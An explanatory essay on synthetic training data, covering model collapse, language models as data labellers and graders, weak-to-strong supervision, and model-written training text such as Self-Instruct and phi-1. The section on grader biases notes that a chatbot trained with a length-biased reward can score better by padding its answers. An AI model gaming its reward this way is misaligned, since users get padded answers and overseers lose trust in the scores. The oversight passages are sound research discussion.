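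One test of this idea used cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change in steps. A fixed rule determines each cell's next color from only its current color and those of its two neighbors. Language models were given a random row of 64 cells and trained to predict the row 48 steps later. By the classical measure of information, the later row adds none, because the starting row and the rule determine it completely.

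The results differed greatly between rules of the same length. Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns, which the models learned almost at once. Rule 30 produces what looks like noise, and training made no progress on it. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide in partly predictable ways, and the loss kept falling as the models learned more of them. All three outputs took the same computing power to generate, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. So computation can create useful training material, but using more of it doesn't guarantee that the material is useful.

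Even reordering data can change what a model learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on records of chess games that gave the moves and then the final board, and others on records that gave the board first. The moves determine the final board, so the board is easy to predict when it comes last. Predicting the moves from the board is harder, and the models trained that way acquired more structure. After further training on two new tasks, they were about as good at chess puzzles as the other models and significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

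Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much a model learns, not whether the knowledge is useful elsewhere. It explains how generated data could be valuable, but it doesn't show that any particular dataset is. Computation also can't supply a fact that the original data didn't imply, such as an alloy's melting point.

### Model collapse with a normal curve

Generated data works worst when each model is trained on unfiltered output from the one before it, with no new information and no attempt to cover rare cases. Small errors then build up, and the models lose variety and accuracy, a failure called model collapse.

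The simplest example uses a normal curve in place of a language model. Suppose we measure the heights of n people and fit a normal curve using their average and variance. We then draw n imaginary heights from that curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat. A sample is usually a little less spread out around its own average than around the true one. If we calculate variance by dividing the sum of squared differences by n, each new curve therefore has, on average, only (n − 1)/n of the previous curve's variance. With n = 100, the variance shrinks by an average of 1% per generation. The expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original after 100 generations, and less than 1% after 500.

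Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead. The expected variance then stays constant, but *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Both results hold because a few runs produce very wide curves, which keep the average constant while most runs become narrower. With n = 100, the median run would keep about 36% of its variance after 100 generations.

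Shumailov and colleagues also describe what happens to individual items, such as words. If a word has less than one chance in M of appearing at each position, a text of M words will contain it less than once on average. If it doesn't appear, a model that copies the text's frequencies exactly will give it a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. Rare items therefore disappear first, which the researchers call early collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and often has far less variety. Neural networks usually give every word a probability above zero, so real losses are less absolute than in this example.

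But a network can also err because it cannot represent the true distribution, or because training does not find the best approximation it can represent. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to the progressive loss of information about real data. The data-processing inequality applies at every generation, so lost information can be recovered only from a source outside the chain of models.

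### The experiment with language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34, meaning it was about as uncertain as if choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each one. This produced an artificial collection the same size as the original, which they used to train the next generation. They repeated this for several generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

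When each new model trained only on text generated by the previous one, later models predicted real Wikipedia articles noticeably worse. The decline was minor when each generation's training also included a random 10% of the original text. The generated text became more typical overall, but it also included more passages that the first model would almost never have written. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with Revival architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

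According to one later reading of the experiment's charts, when the original text was left out of training, perplexity eventually settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which is an increase in loss of about 0.12 to 0.41 nats. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that a hundredfold increase in compute would lower Chinchilla's loss by about 0.09 nats. The comparison is rough because the texts and models differ, but the damage is not trivial.

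Part of the decline may come from using beam search to generate the text. Beam search keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and discards the rest, so it favors common phrasing even when the model has learned rare phrases. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when models learn from a narrow selection of their predecessors' output. Sampling more widely might have slowed the decline.

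### Keeping the original data

Shumailov and colleagues replaced most or all of the data at each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether collapse also happens when developers keep the old data and add generated text to it. They trained small language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories totaling 470 million tokens. Each model generated a new collection of the same size. They then trained the next model from scratch, either on that collection alone or on the original stories plus all the text generated so far.

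Replacing the data made the loss rise with each generation, and more conservative sampling made it rise faster, which supports the concern about beam search. Keeping the data held the loss steady or lowered it. The larger amount of text doesn't fully explain this, since models trained on an equally large but wholly generated collection still got worse, though more slowly. The original stories, although written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, seem to have kept the later models from getting worse.

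Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, where they can calculate the error exactly. If each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, its error includes the noise from every earlier round, so the error after n generations is n times the first model's. If all the data accumulate, round i makes up only 1/i of the data, so its contribution to the squared error falls to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If the collection grows but contains only generated data, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

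| Training data for each new model | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest output, always the same amount | 10 | 100 |
| Only the latest output, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data plus all earlier output | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Each error is a multiple of the error of the first model, which trained only on real data. Accumulating data therefore keeps the error from growing without limit in this setting, but every later generation is still worse than the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also reports an earlier finding that accumulating generated data can produce a worse final model than training on real data alone. In the story experiment, the models that kept the old data also trained for more steps, which may help explain why their loss sometimes fell.

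Accumulating data worked less well for images of faces. Error still rose, though much more slowly than when new images replaced old ones. The generated faces kept major differences, such as gender, but lost smaller ones, such as glasses. A developer who checked only the average error could miss this loss.

### When more data stops helping

*Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), considers a single round of training on mixed data. They ask whether error keeps falling as the amount of data grows, if a fixed share of it is synthetic. In their simplest regression model, the error is approximately

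σ²d/n + p²c²,

where n is the number of examples, d the number of quantities to learn, σ² the noise in the examples, p the synthetic share, and c² the mismatch between synthetic and real data. More data reduces the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the error eventually stops falling.

The paper emphasizes that even a 1% share can cause this, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites 0.1%. Under the formula, any fixed share of mismatched data, however small, sets a lower limit on the error, but the limit is proportional to the square of the share. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 1% share sets the limit at 0.0001 and a 10% share sets it at 0.01. With 100 quantities to learn, the error from a 1% share equals the error from noise at a million examples, and the error from a 10% share does so at 10,000. In principle, a little synthetic data can therefore stop scaling from helping, but possibly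 only after the error has become too small to matter.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-2 on children's stories, some from the original collection and some written by a smaller GPT-2 model trained on that collection. With the generated stories included, loss fell more slowly as the amount of text grew. The researchers expect the loss eventually to level off, or at least to fall much more slowly, but the language experiment doesn't show that it will. In a test with handwritten digits, where they added noise to the generated labels, the error did level off.

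The paper defines synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. By that definition, Victorian novels would count as synthetic if the test used modern news. The theorem therefore applies to mismatched data whether a person or a model wrote it. It also measures success by agreement with real data, which suits predicting web pages better than solving equations. Checked solutions could differ greatly from the web's mixture of right and wrong answers and still be better training material.

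This result is compatible with the one about accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that error can stay below an upper limit over many generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues show that mismatched data can keep it above a lower limit. Both can be true of a model that is slightly worse than it would have been with real data alone.

### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of "model collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight in 28 papers. Some researchers count any increase in error, while others require the error to grow without limit. Other definitions concern vanishing variety, lost rare cases, invented output or a change in the scaling law. In one image experiment, a measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser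 and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) says the field still has no general definition.

Even the theorem about normal curves combines two effects. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the fitted curve moves arbitrarily far from the original on average. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this distance grows because the curve's center drifts a little with each new sample. The curve's variance also shrinks, but that alone would not make the distance grow without limit.

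In a simple model that copies word frequencies, the expected number of generations before total collapse, when only one word remains, is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original data. By this calculation, with about a quadrillion tokens of text, people could train trillions of models before noticing that collapse was approaching.

That is reassuring about total collapse, but rare material can still be lost. In the same model, an item that appears once in a collection has a 37% chance of disappearing in the next generation, however large the collection is. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare data to be lost, and say nobody knows how much or how quickly. They think a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely, but some of them had also worked on the accumulation experiments, so their judgment isn't independent support for that result.

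### How laboratories train

Companies publish too little about their training data to say exactly what each one does in 2026, but they have no reason to delete their human text and train only on a predecessor's output, as in the worst experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that developers usually add generated text to a growing collection of real text while improving their filters. They also believed the leading laboratories already held large collections of text from before generated pages became common. Since then, reinforcement learning and the shortage of text have given developers more reason to generate data and select it carefully.

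Accumulation is therefore the closest of these settings to current practice, although the experiments leave out much of the selection developers do. Developers can also use one finished model to generate data for many student models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model trained entirely on another model's output need not collapse, provided that the information reaching it comes only from stable sources, which can include a teacher model that no longer changes.

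The closest large test is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), which covered more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, but only one round of training on generated text. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with web pages that a model had rephrased, but they found some of the predicted damage with mixtures that included textbooks a model had written from scratch. One likely reason is that a rephrased page still depends on something a person wrote, while a new textbook depends mostly on what the model had already learned.

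Developers have less control over web pages that people publish with a model's help, since they often can't tell which model wrote them or whether anyone checked them. Dohmatob and colleagues' result is most relevant to these pages, because adding more of this text could leave the same errors in place. Keeping older human text would preserve rare knowledge from the time before such pages became common, but it can't supply rare facts about later events. Developers can look for those losses by testing models separately on unusual subjects and less common languages, since the losses would barely change an average over ordinary web text.

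## Language models as labellers of data

Labelling is the simplest way to get training data from a language model, because the examples already exist. A developer may have 10,000 film reviews and want to know which are positive, or 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers and want to know which answer in each pair is better. The language model supplies the missing answer, category or preference, and a student model trains on the labelled examples. The student may also learn the language model's mistakes, and the harm depends on how many there are and whether they follow a pattern.

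### GPT-3 as a labeler

In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 as a labeller on nine tasks. Six were classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news stories by topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other three required writing a headline, a summary or a question about a passage. The team gave GPT-3 a prompt containing one to eight labelled examples followed by the new case, and used its continuation as the label. They then trained much smaller models on up to 5,120 GPT-3-labelled cases per task and compared them with the same models trained on human labels.

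Labeling enough data to reach the same student model performance cost 50% to 96% less with GPT-3 than with human labelers. The largest saving was on film reviews, where $1.10 of GPT-3 labeling worked as well as $27.50 of human labeling. At the prices the team used, $27.50 buys 250 human labels and $1.10 buys at most about 475 from GPT-3, so a GPT-3 label cost about a fiftieth as much as a human one and was at least half as useful for training.

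The saving applied only to small budgets, and human labels produced better student models when the budget was large. The human labels came with each dataset, and the team assigned them a crowdsourcing price of 11 cents or more. Real labeling often costs more, because several people label each case.

Wang and colleagues also tried paying people to relabel only the cases where GPT-3's confidence scores were lowest. These scores were a good guide to accuracy. On a task that involved classifying questions by the type of answer they call for, 95% of the labels in the top tenth by confidence were correct. Having people relabel the lowest-scoring cases raised the student's accuracy from 77% to 80% for the same $2.20. However, this method misses GPT-3's confident mistakes, because people never check them. The team also warned that GPT-3 was not reliable enough for high-stakes labelling, such as identifying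 toxic language.

*Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2022) repeated the film review test with a later version of GPT-3 and a smaller student model.

| Who labeled the reviews | Number of labels | Cost | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,000 | $11 | 87.8% |
| GPT-3 | 6,000 | $23 | 89.3% |
| People | 3,000 | $221 to $300 | 88.5% |
| People | 67,349 | $4,800 to $6,700 | 93.5% |

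GPT-3 failed at a harder task, identifying which of 64 relations, such as "head of government", connects two names in a sentence. Ding and colleagues tried five prompts, and every model trained on the resulting labels scored below 0.2 out of 100 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A model trained on 704 human labels scored 34. The prompt had room for only one example of each relation, and the team bought only 384 labels per prompt, so the result may not apply to current models, which accept far longer prompts. GPT-3 did much better when the team had it generate text instead of labeling it, by naming a relation and asking for a sentence that expressed it.

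### Comparisons with crowd workers

Researchers had often paid crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a few cents each, to label data. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Both followed the same written instructions to sort 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. Measured against labels from trained research assistants, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the workers on average, and it cost about a thirtieth as much.

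ChatGPT was also very consistent. Two runs at its default setting gave the same label 91% of the time, while two research assistants agreed 79% of the time and two crowd workers 56%. This consistency is limited evidence that the labels were correct, since a model that misapplies a category will probably misapply it the same way twice. When Gilardi and colleagues had ChatGPT label tweets from 2023 by whether they were about content moderation, only 59% of its labels were correct.

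Critics objected that experienced researchers don't use crowd workers this way. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore compared GPT-4 with a well-run crowdsourcing process. They screened 415 workers, removed careless ones between batches, and collected 20 labels for each item on each of two interfaces. The task was to sort 3,177 fragments of scientific abstracts into background, purpose, method, findings and other. The workers' labels were 81.5% accurate when combined by the best method, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4's labels.

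Poor management of the workers probably accounts for a good deal of the 25-point gap, though the two studies can't show exactly how much because their tasks and models differ. Combining GPT-4's labels with those of the crowd raised accuracy to 87.5%. The crowd was better than GPT-4 at recognizing findings but worse at everything else, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

### When wrong labels cancel out

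Suppose a teacher labels film reviews correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, so a mistake on one review doesn't make a mistake on a similar review more likely. If a student in effect takes the majority label among 25 similar reviews, it is wrong only when at least 13 of those labels are wrong. The probability of that is about 0.04%, so the student is far more accurate than its teacher.

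Neural networks can learn from data with some wrong labels because they tend to treat similar inputs alike, so the correct labels on similar examples outweigh a wrong one. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested the limits of this in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), using images of handwritten digits. For every correctly labeled image, they added 100 with random labels. About 11% of the labels were then correct, while each wrong digit appeared just under 10% of the time. The network still read more than 90% of new digits correctly.

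Noise increases the amount of data a student needs. With 10 random labels for each correct one, the network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed 10,000. If labels are cheap enough, a developer can buy more. Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others, and the network still performed well as long as the correct label remained the most common.

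This helps explain why some of the small models that Wang and colleagues trained on GPT-3's labels became more accurate than GPT-3 itself. They give a theorem under which the student's error is at most 2/(c − 1) times the teacher's, where c is roughly how many times larger a group of cases becomes when one adds similar cases from the same class. If c is 5, the student makes at most half as many errors as the teacher. The bound guarantees an improvement only if c is above 3, and it fails if the teacher's mistakes form a cluster of their own. It also applies only to the best possible student, so a student trained in practice can do worse. In the film review test by Ding and colleagues, GPT-3 was 95.8% accurate when it labeled the test reviews directly, which was well above the accuracy of any student trained on its labels.

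*Transcendence* (2024) describes chess models trained only on games by players up to a certain skill level. Some of the models became stronger than those players. A model that always picks the most probable move is in effect taking a vote among the players it learned from, which removes blunders that only a few of them would make. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that this requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated.

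### When they all point the same way

Now suppose the teacher mislabels every sarcastic review, and 5% of reviews are sarcastic. It can still be right 80% of the time overall if it gets 84% of the others right. With enough labels, a student could become nearly perfect on sincere reviews while getting every sarcastic one wrong, because none of the sarcastic reviews would be labelled correctly. More labels from the same teacher would only reinforce the error. Taking a majority can even reduce accuracy. If the teacher is right 40% of the time on some type of review, the majority of 25 labels is right only 15% of the time.

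The results on noise don't cover this situation. In the digit experiments, the wrong labels could depend on which digit an image showed, but not on the particular image. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) leaves to future work any noise that depends on the individual case. Sarcasm is a realistic example. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models relied on surface cues and did worse on sarcasm and hate speech.

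A pattern of errors can also bias the results of a study that uses the labels directly. Suppose 30% of the posts in each of two online communities are negative. In the first, a third of the negative posts are sarcastic and a model labels those as positive, so it reports 20% negative posts. In the second, sarcasm is rarer and the model reports 28%. Its labels are about 94% accurate overall, but a researcher comparing a thousand posts from each community would find a highly significant difference that doesn't exist. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that errors correlated with what a researcher is studying bias the result however small the average error is.

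In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached with human labels. The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, compared with 53% for random labels.

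Some of those errors are less serious than they sound, because a result just inside the usual significance threshold counts as the opposite of one just outside it. Conclusions were least reliable near that threshold, but Baumann and colleagues also found high error rates far from it. On several tasks, models did worse than simulated labels with the same accuracy but random errors, as one would expect if the models' errors followed a pattern. By choosing among models and prompts, a dishonest researcher could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect.

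Using only 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. But such a small sample will miss many real differences.

### What happens with better human labels

All this assumes that the human labels are correct, which Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) doubt in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three, all PhD students with political science training, labeled 100 texts from each of 14 studies, and thirteen models labeled the same texts from the same instructions. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the seven studies where the human annotators agreed most, their agreement with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had between 0.47 and 0.64 agreement with them. In the other seven, the annotators' agreement with each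 other was only 0.28, and the same models had between 0.29 and 0.44 agreement with them.

The models also disagreed with people mostly on texts that people disagreed about among themselves. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the vague instructions for one study, agreement among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement also rose for most of the newer models. Many apparent model errors are therefore cases where the instructions are unclear.

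This probably doesn't explain the wrong conclusions that Baumann and colleagues found, because they had removed texts on which their annotators disagreed. The 2026 comparison also used newer models, up to GPT-5.5, while the newest in the 2025 study were models such as GPT-4o. A model could also misread a rare kind of text every time and still get a very high overall score for agreement with people.

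The comparison is weaker evidence about experts, because the three coders were not specialists in all 14 subjects and had no practice on the tasks, and subject specialists labeled only some texts from two of the studies. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites a test of 11 models on 20 tasks in which the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) concludes that researchers have to check for each new task whether a model beats trained non-experts. That advice is tedious to follow but seems right, given how much the results vary.

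Taking a vote among several models corrects fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer or are more accurate.

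### Labels of preference

Chatbot developers also need labels for questions with no single correct answer, such as which of two replies is more helpful. Usually, people compare pairs of replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Its predictions then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model instead of people to judge which replies were less harmful. They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. The model answered harmful requests, criticized its answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. The model then compared pairs of replies using the principles, and the researchers trained the reward model on its choices. People still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness. Human judges found the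 resulting assistant less harmful than ones trained on human feedback, and it explained its objections to a request instead of refusing evasively.

This replaces thousands of human judgments about harm with a few sentences of rules. It is much cheaper, and anyone can read the rules. But if the model misreads a rule, it can repeat the mistake in every comparison that uses that rule.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI feedback in *RLAIF* (2023). For summaries, people preferred the model trained with either kind of feedback to a model trained with neither about 70% of the time, and they liked the two trained models equally well. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, with 88% of replies judged harmless against 76% for human feedback. The labelling model's choices sometimes depended on which reply came first, so the team had it judge each pair in both orders and averaged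 the results.

Developers have since used graders with written criteria more often. For a medical question, the criteria might include whether the reply tells the patient to call an ambulance and whether it asks about other medicines. Narrow questions like these should leave less room for a grader's general preferences. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) nevertheless finds that language models and cheaper models built for such decisions agreed with each other more than with human labels. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialized model's confident errors and, like that model, gave lower marks than people did. Overly literal reading and a tendency to avoid top marks are both possible causes, but the data can't distinguish between them.

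*The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) lists other known biases, including a preference for long answers, for answers in a particular position and for the grader's own output. Judging each pair of answers in both orders deals with the position bias, but the length bias has no similarly simple fix. In reinforcement learning, the length bias becomes part of the reward, so a chatbot can score better by padding its answers.

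Adding more graders helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten model graders and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. If n graders have an average correlation of r, the usual formula for the equivalent number of independent graders is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For these ten graders, that gives the equivalent of about 3.5 independent ones, which matches the paper's figure. Even a thousand graders with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better when an analysis that accounted for them did not. Hossain and colleagues recommend first using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared errors.

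### Weaker models labeling for stronger ones

If models become better than people at a task, people will be the less reliable labelers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where a model about as capable as GPT-2 labeled examples for GPT-4. They measured how much of the gap between the two GPT-4 recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

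where the ceiling is GPT-4's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on a weaker model's labels typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when training also encouraged it to keep its own confident answers where the weaker model disagreed. It recovered much less when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer.

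This is probably because pretraining had already given GPT-4 most of the ability it needed, and the labels mainly showed it which task to do. Weak labels can be enough to bring out an ability, but this result is poor evidence that they can create one. The researchers also warned that a student model may imitate people's errors more easily than a small model's errors, because a model trained on so much human writing is good at predicting what people would say.

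Goel, Strüber and colleagues followed this up in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They found that the gains depended heavily on the teacher and student having learned different things. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, which *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also reports. If that continues, a student will be less likely to detect its teacher's labelling mistakes, because it would have made many of them itself.

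## Language models as writers of training text

Labeling requires existing examples, but language models can also write examples themselves, which matters more as developers run short of human text. A developer can have a model write instructions and answers, rewrite pages people have published, or compose new documents from little more than a topic. The less human text the model starts from, the more a system trained on its output depends on what the model has learned and how varied its writing is.

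### Instructions and answers

Writing the instructions and answers that turn a pretrained model into an assistant takes people a long time, and they tend to think of the same few kinds of task. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write nearly all of the examples, starting from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. In each round, a program put eight instructions into a prompt, six written by people and two written earlier by GPT-3, and GPT-3 added new ones. It then wrote an input and an answer for each. For classification tasks it chose the answer first, because when it wrote the inputs first, they tended to have the same answer. For example, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, most of those inputs had none.

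The program discarded instructions that were worded too much like existing ones, which left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% had an instruction that described a valid task, but only 58% had an acceptable answer and 54% were valid in every part.

Training GPT-3 on this data nevertheless raised its score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference answer. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human-written answers and private user data, scored 40.8.

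This seems to conflict with the principle that a model has nothing to learn, on average, from its own unselected output. But GPT-3 wrote the examples with worked tasks in its prompt, and the trained model had to respond without them. The data therefore contained a pattern for responding to instructions that the model lacked without those tasks. The original GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant or repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have, so learning the right form probably explains much of the gain. Examples with wrong answers can still teach that form. The experiment is much weaker evidence that a model can teach itself new facts or skills.

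A developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes how the developers of the Alpaca model generated questions by the Self-Instruct method but took the answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs is called distillation.

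In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used human-written web documents as the answers in their training data. A model wrote an instruction that each document might answer, then selected the best pairs for training. On a public leaderboard, their model after two rounds beat every other model built on Meta's LLaMA that didn't use distillation. Because the model wrote only the instructions, the answers were as accurate as the web documents they came from.

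### Rewriting the web

Developers can use the same idea for pretraining by having a model reword web pages without changing their content. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B, a small open model, rewrite passages from a public collection of web text, each in a particular style, such as that of Wikipedia or a series of questions and answers. They limited passages to 300 tokens because longer ones often lost information when reworded. They then trained new models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text, because models trained only on the tidy rewrites did worse on the messier text that people write.

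A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 85 billion tokens of web text plus rewritten versions of it averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding. Models trained on the original text alone averaged about 47.4%, even when they had twice as much of it. Maini and colleagues estimate that rewriting made pretraining about three times faster. Cruder ways of varying the text, such as substituting synonyms or deleting random words, were much less effective.

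They emphasize that rewriting can't add knowledge and only helps a model learn faster, but one of their results suggests an exception. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Training on rewritten text alone raised the score from 34.1% to 44.0%. They suspect that Mistral corrected some misconceptions as it rewrote. If so, the trained model learned something that wasn't in the original pages. That would be welcome here, but the same process could replace a correct but unusual claim with a common mistake.

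Rewriting also takes a lot of computing time. Maini and colleagues put it at about 25,000 hours on a single GPU, compared with 6,000 hours to train one of their 1.3-billion-parameter models. The speeds they report imply closer to 28,000 and 11,000 hours, but rewriting takes longer than training either way. The trade-off is better for larger models. A 13-billion-parameter model would take about 30,000 hours to train, so a threefold speed-up would save 20,000 of them, and the developer could reuse the rewritten text for other models.

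*RePro* (2025) tested whether the extra compute used for rewriting explained the benefit. Its baseline was a 1-billion-parameter model that used all its compute for training, making four passes over the best 40% of the original text. A model trained partly on rewritten text did better in all five test categories with the same total compute, including the compute used for rewriting.

### Textbooks for a model

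Microsoft made the best-known attempt to compose new documents in order to train phi-1, a small programming model. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, thought that ordinary code from the web was poor teaching material because much of it depends on other files or only sets options, and the instructive parts are often badly explained. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 samples for usefulness to a beginner, trained a simple classifier on the ratings, and used it to filter 35 billion tokens of code down to 6 billion.

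GPT-3.5 then wrote almost a billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of short exercises with solutions. A language model given the same request repeatedly tends to write about the same concepts with minor changes. To get more variety, Gunasekar and colleagues specified different topics and readers for the textbooks, and different function names for the exercises.

phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters and read just over 50 billion tokens in training, including repeats. On HumanEval, a test of 164 short Python problems, 50.6% of its first attempts were correct. StarCoder, a model 12 times larger and trained on a trillion tokens, scored 33.6%, or 40.8% with a better prompt. phi-1 even beat the 47% reported for GPT-3.5, which had written its lessons. A student can beat its teacher on a narrow task if the lessons concentrate on that task.

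The title "Textbooks Are All You Need" overstates how much the textbooks contributed. In a smaller version of the model, with 350 million parameters, filtering the web code raised the score on HumanEval from 12% to 18%, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20%. After training on the exercises, the model scored 45%. Both the exercises and HumanEval give the model a description of a function to complete, so people suspected that the test had leaked into the training data.

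### Whether the test leaked in

Gunasekar and colleagues investigated this by splitting the HumanEval problems into those with a close match in the exercises and those without. They also removed the close matches from the exercises and retrained the model.

| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without the matches | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a close match in the exercises | 71 | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
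| Without one | 93 | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All | 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

Copying can't explain most of phi-1's success, because removing the training exercises that matched test problems didn't change its overall score. Removing 40% of the exercises, including ones only vaguely similar to the test problems, still left it with a score of 45.1%. The test problems that had matches also seem to be easier, since StarCoder did better on them too.

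But phi-1's original lead over StarCoder came entirely from problems that resembled its exercises. A separate team also wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the models' solutions. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, although Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score significantly higher. Matching StarCoder is impressive for such a small model, but phi-1's large lead on HumanEval mostly reflects practice on that kind of problem.

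Test questions that leak into training data through generated text are hard to detect. Developers usually look for long runs of words that the training data shares with a test, and a paraphrase doesn't contain any. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained models on reworded test questions to measure how much this could affect scores. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 went from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the usual check didn't detect the reworded questions. They also found paraphrases of 12.8% of the HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises written by GPT-3.5. Such leaks can be unintentional, because a model trained on a test may reproduce its questions when someone requests exercises.

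New questions are the best protection against inflated test scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 problems as hard as those in GSM8K. Phi models of almost every size did worse on the new problems, which suggests their published scores were inflated. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model over 25 times larger. So the textbook method produced a real improvement, along with some overfitting to the test.

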